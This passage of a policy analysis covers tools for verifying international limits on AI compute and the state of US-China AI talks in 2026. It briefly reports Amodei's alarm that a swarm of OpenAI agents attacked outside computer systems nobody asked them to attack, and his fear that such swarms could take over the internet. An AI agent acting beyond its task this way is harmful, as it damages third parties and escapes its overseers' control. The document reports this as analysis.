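Besides confirming its declared work, the owner has to rule out any other large use of the same chips. In the usual method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, the owner adds up all the chip time it can explain and argues that too little is left for a violation.

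How much of a site's computation its owner must account for depends on the limit on the size of a run. At half its peak speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP in six months. If the owner accounts for 95% of that, the other 5% would be enough for a run of 8×10²⁵ FLOP. That run would be far below the 10²⁷ FLOP ban in *A Narrow Path* but 80 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a run above MIRI's limit, the owner would have to account for all but 0.06% of the site's computation.

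Even honest accounts of compute use will be inexact. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may actually have used 1.5×10²⁵, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Compute accounting therefore suits high limits much better than low ones.

### Saved snapshots and recomputation

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs after they finish. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy this part to the owner's storage and save a hash of it on the chip. A hash is a short code that in practice only the same data can produce. The owner would also keep a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings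 and several intermediate versions of the model.

Later, an inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript that explains each one. The two sides then repeat a few short segments of the run on a small cluster that both trust. If the transcript is genuine, they should get almost the same weights as the owner did. Small differences are normal because the hardware doesn't behave identically each time.

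The inspector can learn from a genuine transcript how much compute and what kind of data the run used, and how well the model does on agreed tests. The trusted cluster has no outside connection and reports only the answers, so the inspector never has to see the model or the data.

The owner has to pay to store intermediate versions of the model, each of which can take up terabytes, and loses computing time while chips pause to save their snapshots. Shavit thought owners would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

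The main weakness is that nobody has proved that inspectors could always recognise a forged transcript. Researchers have fooled earlier tests of this kind, and a government might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggested making owners commit to their data and settings before a run begins. But this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist when training starts. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning a great deal.

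The scheme also depends on the chips' software being able to detect when they are training a model. The same chips can run climate simulations, and Shavit saw no simple way to distinguish these from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster to show that it ran nothing undeclared. The method doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The paper doesn't try to determine whether the declared work itself obeys the rules.

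### How many records inspectors need to check

Inspectors can't recompute everything, but a random sample can be enough. If 1% of a site's records come from a violation, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors who check 300 records therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one from the violation.

| Share of records from the violation | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
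|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the site has little effect on the chance of finding a violation, as long as the site has many more records than inspectors check. A less reliable test lowers that chance considerably. If recomputation detects a forged record only half the time, checking 300 records gives a 78% chance of finding the violation.

Shavit estimated how many chip inspections this would take, assuming that each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a training run within a month of its end. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,000 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's 2020 model. They would need only 60 to catch a run 400 times larger, because it would occupy many more chips.

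Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed that each inspector would check 1,000 chips a year and that the world would have the equivalent of about 30 million H100s, which it probably has by now. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's compute, so if compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the world would need about 1,600 inspectors two years later. If governments also cut the FLOP limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would need about 14,000.

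As with lists of sites, sampling can't find what a country never declared. If a violation took place entirely on undeclared chips, none of the listed records would show it, however many inspectors sampled. Shavit's scheme therefore requires a directory of who owns every chip, and the scheme can't replace the search for hidden capacity.

### Sensors on power and network traffic

Inspectors could also measure how much power chips draw. Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so a sensor on the supply cable can give some idea of what a chip is doing without reading its code or data.

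One approach is to use labelled examples to teach a program to recognise AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that two studies from 2026 reached 97% and 98% accuracy. But when operators disguised the training in ways the programs had not seen, detection sometimes fell below 50%. In one of the studies, a second test raised detection back to at least 98%.

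Scher and Thiergart suggested recording permitted work instead. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the agreement allows the work, and record the chips' power use as a signature. After that, they can check for departures from the signature without seeing the code, and investigate any they find. This should be harder to fool, because forbidden work has to look like one particular permitted task.

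Kimpson tested this idea on a single Nvidia H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe clamped around a supply cable. He fitted a detector using only recordings of idle periods and inference, then tested it on training, including training disguised in five ways. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

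That is an impressive result for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would set off thousands of sensors at once, but they might then miss small runs. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

The detector also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But if forbidden training gets into the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can run a known training job to check that the detector reacts, but Kimpson found that this doesn't catch every such failure. He used a very small model, with 168 million parameters,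 and did not test an operator who adjusts to the detector. Commercial operators change their models often, and each major change would require a new recording and another look at the code.

Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips or servers, would give inspectors much more detail. Inspectors could compare the traffic with what the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Simpler taps see only part of the traffic, and inspectors can't use encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. A tap would also handle a company's most sensitive data, so both sides would need to examine its design and watch its manufacture.

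### Limits on connections between chips

A country could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of about 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. A model answering questions in text needs to receive and send only words. Training one model across many groups normally requires the chips to keep exchanging corrections to billions of weights, which they estimate takes about 1.5 million times as much traffic.

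Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment, in person and with security cameras, without seeing any code. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each group of chips would be limited to 125 kilobytes a second in each direction. At that speed, loading Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model onto a group would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow faster transfers, perhaps every two days.

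Better distributed training methods could weaken the limits. Scher and Thiergart think that existing techniques combined might reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, which would still leave a 150-fold gap between training and inference. Developers can also divide a model's layers among the groups, which requires less communication to begin with. But in Scher and Thiergart's example, even after a 100-fold improvement, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's was.

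The limits do not prevent training inside a group. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s could exceed MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three months, but would need more than 200 years to reach 10²⁷. The limits could also make it impractical to generate images and video. They would have less effect if developers came to spend most of their training compute on generating data with existing models, because generating data is inference.

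This still looks like one of the most practical options for an agreement with a high threshold, because it physically prevents the activity and doesn't require inspectors to interpret ambiguous measurements.

### Security features inside chips

Chips could provide evidence of what they were used for. Many already have secure boot, which is meant to ensure that they start only with approved basic software. Some also have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Using these features, a chip could sign a certificate that a particular model was produced from particular code and data.

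Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because it deals directly with the code and data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially.

Verification between rivals is much harder than a pilot between partners who trust each other, because a rival government would have the chips in its own buildings and could take as long as it liked to break into them. Security features on chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. The United States would also have to trust certificates from Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust certificates from Nvidia's.

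Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in a chip after making it. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures. Existing chips may therefore never be secure enough for this purpose.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that lets a chip owner prove a statement about a computation without revealing anything else about it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that these proofs still took too much computation for anything but narrow uses in AI.

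### Programmable hardware guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate, simpler processor that checks it. All of the chip's data and instructions would pass through this processor. Both governments could study the processor's published design and take samples apart to check that they match it.

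The processors would sign records of what their chips did and combine them into a single statement. The statement could say, for example, that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure to outsiders. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing keys and could permanently disable the chip.

The processor could also enforce rules, for example by halting a training run that exceeds a limit unless several governments approve it. This would make a promise to stop more believable, because a state that had installed such chips could not easily restart a forbidden run after a change of leader. The effect would be similar to that of the foreclosure guarantees Patell and Guest describe. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the arrangement by producing them without the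 extra processor.

A device that can block computation also gives power to whoever controls its rules. Petrie and colleagues would either require several major states to approve any change to those rules, or leave enforcement out and use the processors only to verify claims. They also admit that no processor can detect what people will do with a result, such as whether someone searching for a software flaw wants to repair it or exploit it.

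Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure versions could take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could design and test one simpler version, a sealed box around existing chips, in less than two years.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors with full access to the code could check a site's work without any new technology, but they would see what its owner most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart treat inspector access and new technology as substitutes, so governments that need an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusive inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven rely on on-site inspectors, four on mechanisms inside chips, four on external devices and three on repeating declared work.

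Employees can also reveal a violation. In a formal whistleblower programme, they would meet the other side's representatives regularly and in private, could see some of what their employer had declared, and might receive a reward for reporting a false statement. Interviewers could question employees separately and look for contradictions in their answers. To protect secrets, the parties would agree beforehand which questions interviewers could ask.

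Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 94% with 287 people, but 18% with 20. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. It would need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

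Whistleblowers are still useful alongside technical tools. A government would probably need engineers, technicians and suppliers to help it defeat a sensor or a chip's security, and any of them might report it.

### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use external devices (network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a government that defeated one would still have to get past the others. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and they don't estimate how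 long that research will take.

Scher and Thiergart do give estimates, which cover both designing a tool and putting it into use.

| Method | Estimated time | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of what chips are used for | Under 1 year | A secure way to store and check them |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under 1 or under 2 years | Network equipment that inspectors can check and adjust |
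| Signatures of power use | Under 2 years | Tests against operators who adapt |
| Confidential Computing secure enough for rivals | 1–4 years | Chips that resist a government with physical access |
| Repeating parts of declared runs | 1–5 years | A cluster both sides trust and a reliable test for forgeries |
| Programmable hardware guarantees | 2–5 years | A trusted processor, a secure enclosure and mass production |

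Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their report dates from November 2024, so several of the tools would exist by now if governments had made that effort. But funding so far has been tiny. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for programmable guarantees in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more generally in 2025. The time estimates are therefore best read as starting when governments begin to take the work seriously.

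The work in 2026 has moved from designs to small prototypes. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing is operating a testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe, on chips that also do ordinary work. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute plans the attacks and that Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The institute will publish the results, including failures, so they should be more informative than a developer's own tests.

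Other facilities are at an even earlier stage. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers free use of a one-cabinet test area in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, but does not guarantee that it will have any AI chips. The field is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on verification in May.

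These projects make it plausible that the tools can work, but a frontier data centre holds hundreds of thousands of chips, and Baker and colleagues note that accurate monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every one. Using one device per rack of 72 chips would reduce the number needed at a site with 100,000 chips to about 1,400, but the measurements would be less precise. None of the projects has yet shown that its tools would withstand a determined government.

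### Testing the tools before there is a limit

Governments could begin Daley's proposed joint tests before they agree on any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. This Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as a model, helped them settle the verification rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified.

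A joint trial with AI chips could be much smaller. Each side could bring a rack of its own chips to a neutral country, run only published models on them and let the other side install sensors, so neither would have to open a working data centre. Petrie and colleagues say a few prototypes of their devices would be enough for useful exercises. Export controls offer another chance to practise, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that tools for checking exported chips could later support international agreements.

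Trials would also produce measurable results that the two sides could tie a build-up to. The host could hide training runs among a month of ordinary work, and the visitors would try to find them. If the visitors found all 20 of 20 hidden runs, the two sides could be 95% confident that the tool catches at least 86% of runs like those. To be equally confident that it catches at least 95%, the visitors would have to find 59 out of 59. The two sides could also count false alarms and have experts try to work out the host's secrets from the sensor data.

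In the schedule imagined earlier, such a trial could come before the first inspection of a working site. The milestone should be to complete the trial and exchange the results by a fixed date. If the milestone required the tool to succeed, a government that wanted to stop the other side's build-up would have a reason to make the test easy. Learning that a tool fails is also useful, because negotiators can then avoid basing a treaty on it.

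A rival could still use trials to stall, proposing one experiment after another while it kept building. So each trial should hold back only a small part of the build-up for a limited time. A future cheater could also learn from the trials what the tools miss. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of verification secret and making others public so that outsiders can look for flaws. In a joint trial, the two sides would share the design of the sensors, which the host needs to trust, but each would keep some of its methods for analysing the data secret.

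## Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have not begun joint trials of this kind. Since 2024 they have agreed to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. None of these commitments limits either country's chips, data centres or training runs, or lets either country check what the other has.

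### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire reports in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts, who outlined the risks they thought both countries shared, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on chips. McGuire worked on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, so this is one side's account.

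That November, in Lima, Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement probably didn't require either country to change its plans, and it provides no way to check compliance. McGuire calls it a sensible step but doubts it can serve as a model, because he can't think of another military capability where both governments would willingly do without AI.

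Little more happened until May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Officials discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the consultations as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

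Xi then came to Washington for a summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

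On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention data centres or chips as subjects for the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called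 on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement but is much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute might be enough for one government but not the other. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

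Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The United States and China appear to have reached no further agreement on AI by early December. The two presidents are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

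### What Washington is willing to discuss

Trump's statements on restraint are hard to reconcile. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says China wants to stop American progress because the United States is at least a year ahead, perhaps eighteen months.

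In November he said the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. But he ruled out any rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also repeated a favourite line, "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent has come closest to explaining how these statements fit together. He told CNBC that the AI race and limits on military autonomy were two very different matters, and that the United States had to stay ahead in the race, partly for defence. He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best protection was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. If the administration shares this view, it can discuss how each country tests models or uses them in war, but will not want to discuss how much compute the United States builds.

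The same distinction appears in US domestic policy. On 29 September the White House released an accord that Trump had signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls on their models, independent auditors and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, but it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. It doesn't limit the size of training runs or data centres.

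Trump doesn't object to arms control in general. At the September summit he argued for nuclear negotiations between the United States, Russia and China, according to the White House summary reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In Shenzhen the three countries' leaders agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. Beijing could make the same objection to talks on compute, since IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much as China.

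### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly carry out the research themselves. The signatories want the ability to slow down but don't specify when it should be used. IFP thinks some preparation is justified but complains that the letter gives little evidence for its claims and could mean many different policies.

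Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI plays a growing role in building its successors and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

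Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verification. At the same time, he asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

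In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build the most powerful systems first. He proposes American legislation with risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A laboratory could obey such limits and still add chips, as long as it used them for other work.

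IFP wants the government to prepare for cooperation before it decides whether to slow anything. IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. At home, a consortium of government and industry would build prototypes, run test facilities and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help. The data centre would be particularly useful for linking compute expansion to progress in talks, because Chinese visitors could carry out a trial inspection there without entering a site that does secret work.

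### What Beijing objects to

China's government says it wants cooperation on AI. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". He has also called for a global governance framework and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

China rejects the kind of cooperation Amodei proposed in his September essay. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan writes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White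 House policy.

Stan also reports a more specific objection from Chinese commentators. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy writer, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking Washington to widen its lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Neither point shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger, but from Beijing's perspective, an agreement that slowed everyone down and left the export controls in place could prolong China's disadvantage.

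Some Chinese scholars would keep chip exports out of the AI dialogue. Before the dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said that discussing them in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. McGuire also wants to exclude export controls, but he wants to stop China from using the talks to get American technology. Separate meetings may well help officials exchange testing methods, but they would complicate a larger bargain, because relief from the controls is the main thing Washington could offer in return for inspections or limits.

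Another possibility is that Beijing mainly wants the talks to continue. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero describes a more defensive motive, saying China urgently needs to stop the spiral of new export controls and sees Trump as its best chance. Both explanations fit Beijing's conduct in Shenzhen, where it promised more cooperation on AI without giving details.

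### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy and co-wrote its study of nuclear restraint with Trachtenberg and Payne. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They first argue that the United States and China want different world orders, that AI will help each get the one it wants, and that an agreement on the technology can't remove the underlying conflict.

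Some people think China favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies don't. The second is that China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

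Dodge and Hochberg also call it a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in one day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are what matter, and they think none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings.

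Their historical examples are the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated without serious consequences, and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They add that treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons they limited, while a cheater could keep learning. Even peaceful cooperation can backfire, as it did under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, when some of the nuclear technology and training that countries received for civilian use helped their weapons programmes.

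The United States and its allies should deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent, and develop their own AI as fast as possible. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the current chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it ten.

Parts of this argument conflict. If nobody can usefully inspect or cap compute, it is hard to see how Washington could keep it from China for a decade. A government that tracks chips well enough to deny them to a rival can also make a fair estimate of how many the rival has. Dodge and Hochberg cite smugglers in Singapore and Chinese organisations renting banned chips through the cloud as evidence that a treaty would be unenforceable, but the same leaks would weaken the controls they recommend. Their example of the model that is switched between tasks during the day also doesn't apply to a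 ceiling on the total number of chips.

Unequal enforcement is a more serious problem. A link would solve part of it, because the United States could punish a refusal without a court or an international body. If China turned inspectors away, the next American data centres would go ahead. But this only works for violations the United States can detect, and verification is weakest at finding hidden capacity. Meanwhile, American companies would be obeying their own government's ceiling.

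McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some dangers and will eventually have to cooperate to manage them, but he doubts that Beijing is ready. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with powerful models, and that it uses safety talks to seek access to technology. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

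He sees three ways to change China's mind. The United States could relax export controls and hope for good faith, wait for a disaster to frighten both sides, or tighten the controls until China is so far behind that it wants limits on American AI. He prefers the last, combined with a dialogue limited to safety. He estimates that "maximum pressure" could extend the American lead from eight months to between eighteen and twenty-four months. In his view, China would then have reason to accept an agreement, and would keep it for fear that the United States, with better AI, would catch it cheating and retaliate.

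Gan's model partly supports this, since a rival that is further behind takes longer to catch up by cheating and needs less monitoring. But the Soviet Union was well behind in missiles in 1964 and still refused a freeze. A country that thinks it can catch up may try harder when the gap widens. Trump also estimates the US lead at a year to eighteen months, close to the lead McGuire thinks would bring Beijing to serious talks, yet there is little sign of that happening.

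Widening the gap has diminishing returns as well. IFP says the United States could raise its compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold, but that doing so would add only several months to its lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models might add another seven months, by an industry estimate. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, if both countries had equally good algorithms, a tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of about a year, and a hundredfold advantage two years. At the slower rate that CNAS cites, the leads would be about 2.2 and 4.4 years.

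### Whether shared fear can replace trust

Supporters of preparation reply that rivals don't have to trust each other to cooperate. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union used "zero-trust" verification, designed on the assumption that the other side might cheat, while they competed in almost everything else. It expects dangerous capabilities to spread as training becomes cheaper, so Chinese companies may eventually face the same risks as American ones. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the related argument that if two countries would both prefer to avoid a race, each mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back.

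McGuire's own account of the Cold War partly supports them. He says Soviet-American nuclear talks produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months, the two countries had signed the hotline agreement and the treaty banning most nuclear tests. They trusted each other no more than before, but both had seen how close they had come to war. McGuire thinks China's leaders lack a comparable experience, and that waiting for one would be reckless.

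Fear did not lead to on-site inspections in 1963, however. Neither agreement included them, and the treaty left out underground tests, the subject of the dispute over inspections. By analogy, fear of losing control of AI might be enough to produce an incident channel, or a limit on very large data centres that satellites can find, but it may not be enough to get inspectors into a building.

Whether the two governments would limit compute also depends on what they fear. Bessent's protocol concerned non-state actors, and fear of them gives each country a reason to guard its models but not to build fewer data centres. Fear of the other country is usually a reason to build more. A government has a reason to limit its own compute along with its rival's only if it fears that its own AI systems might escape control, or that the race makes this more likely. Xi's remarks about human control and Trump's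 worry about AI being "too super" could be early signs of that fear, but so far neither man has offered to give up any compute because of it.

### The proposals closest to a link

No government appears to have proposed making its compute expansion depend on talks about verification. No author seems to have worked the idea out in detail either, though several have proposed parts of it.

| Proposal | What the United States would hold back | What the decision depends on | Role of talks with China |
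|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | The riskiest automated AI research | Whether the research passes a risk threshold | Write guidelines and prepare verification |
| Amodei | The speed of progress at frontier companies | Whether safety work is keeping up | Coordinate where possible, with export controls in place |
| McGuire | Nothing now, perhaps modest limits later | Whether a larger lead changes Beijing's position | Discuss safety only, and prepare for a later agreement |
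| A compute link | Growth in the country's total compute | Whether China meets verified milestones | Set and check the milestones |

IFP's proposal is also conditional, but its risk threshold does not depend on what China does. This keeps Beijing from controlling American decisions, but it also gives Beijing no reason to admit inspectors, since the United States would slow down for its own safety anyway.

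Under McGuire's approach, the United States would increase its lead so that China came to want a deal, much as NATO deployed missiles that it might later remove. But he doesn't specify how far the pressure would go, what China would have to accept or what Washington would then give up, so Beijing can't easily tell a bargaining position from an attempt to win outright. His pressure also works mainly by denying compute to China, whereas linking compute expansion to verification talks would hold back compute in the United States.

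Amodei comes closest to saying that both countries should restrain themselves. But he would slow American companies whatever China did, and keep the export controls even if China cooperated. So China would get the American slowdown without doing anything in return, and cooperating wouldn't earn it the relief from export controls that it wants.

### Does China fear the American build-up enough?

For a link to work, China would have to prefer inspections or limits to more American compute. There is some evidence that American AI worries Beijing. Mythos alarmed Chinese officials in the spring, and in September a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would gain from a general slowdown, it should also be willing to make some concessions to get one.

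Beijing's public complaints are mostly about chips it can't buy, and rarely about American data centres. It may believe that better algorithms and its own chip industry will make the amount of American compute less important. Washington could learn more by asking in their dialogue which American uses of compute Beijing considers most dangerous.

### Would either country believe a promise to stop?

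Beijing has more reason to doubt an American promise to stop expanding AI compute than a threat to expand it, and Trump has added to that doubt. He has said that whoever wins AI wins everything, which implies that the build-up is worth more than any deal. In November he told reporters that communities should make data-centre companies pay, but added, "don't shut them off".

He also said that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, more American-owned compute will be in one country, which would make it simpler to declare. But the domestic build-up would also be bigger, so the United States would give up more by accepting a ceiling on it.

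Chinese officials have reason to wonder who speaks for the US government. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, and that President Trump has acknowledged both views. The new restrictions on renting American chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Even if the timing was accidental, it will have made American assurances of restraint harder to believe.

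China's promises would raise different doubts. McGuire thinks China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, and Dodge and Hochberg think it would cheat from the start. China hasn't yet offered any restraint on compute for the United States to test.

### What would the two sides count as progress?

The United States and China have no agreed measure of progress in their talks. Neither an exchange of "best practices" nor a commitment to more cooperation can fail in a way that both sides would recognise. If Washington had tied the expansion of its data centres to progress in the dialogue, China could argue that it had met the condition in September and again in November, without disclosing where any of its chips are.

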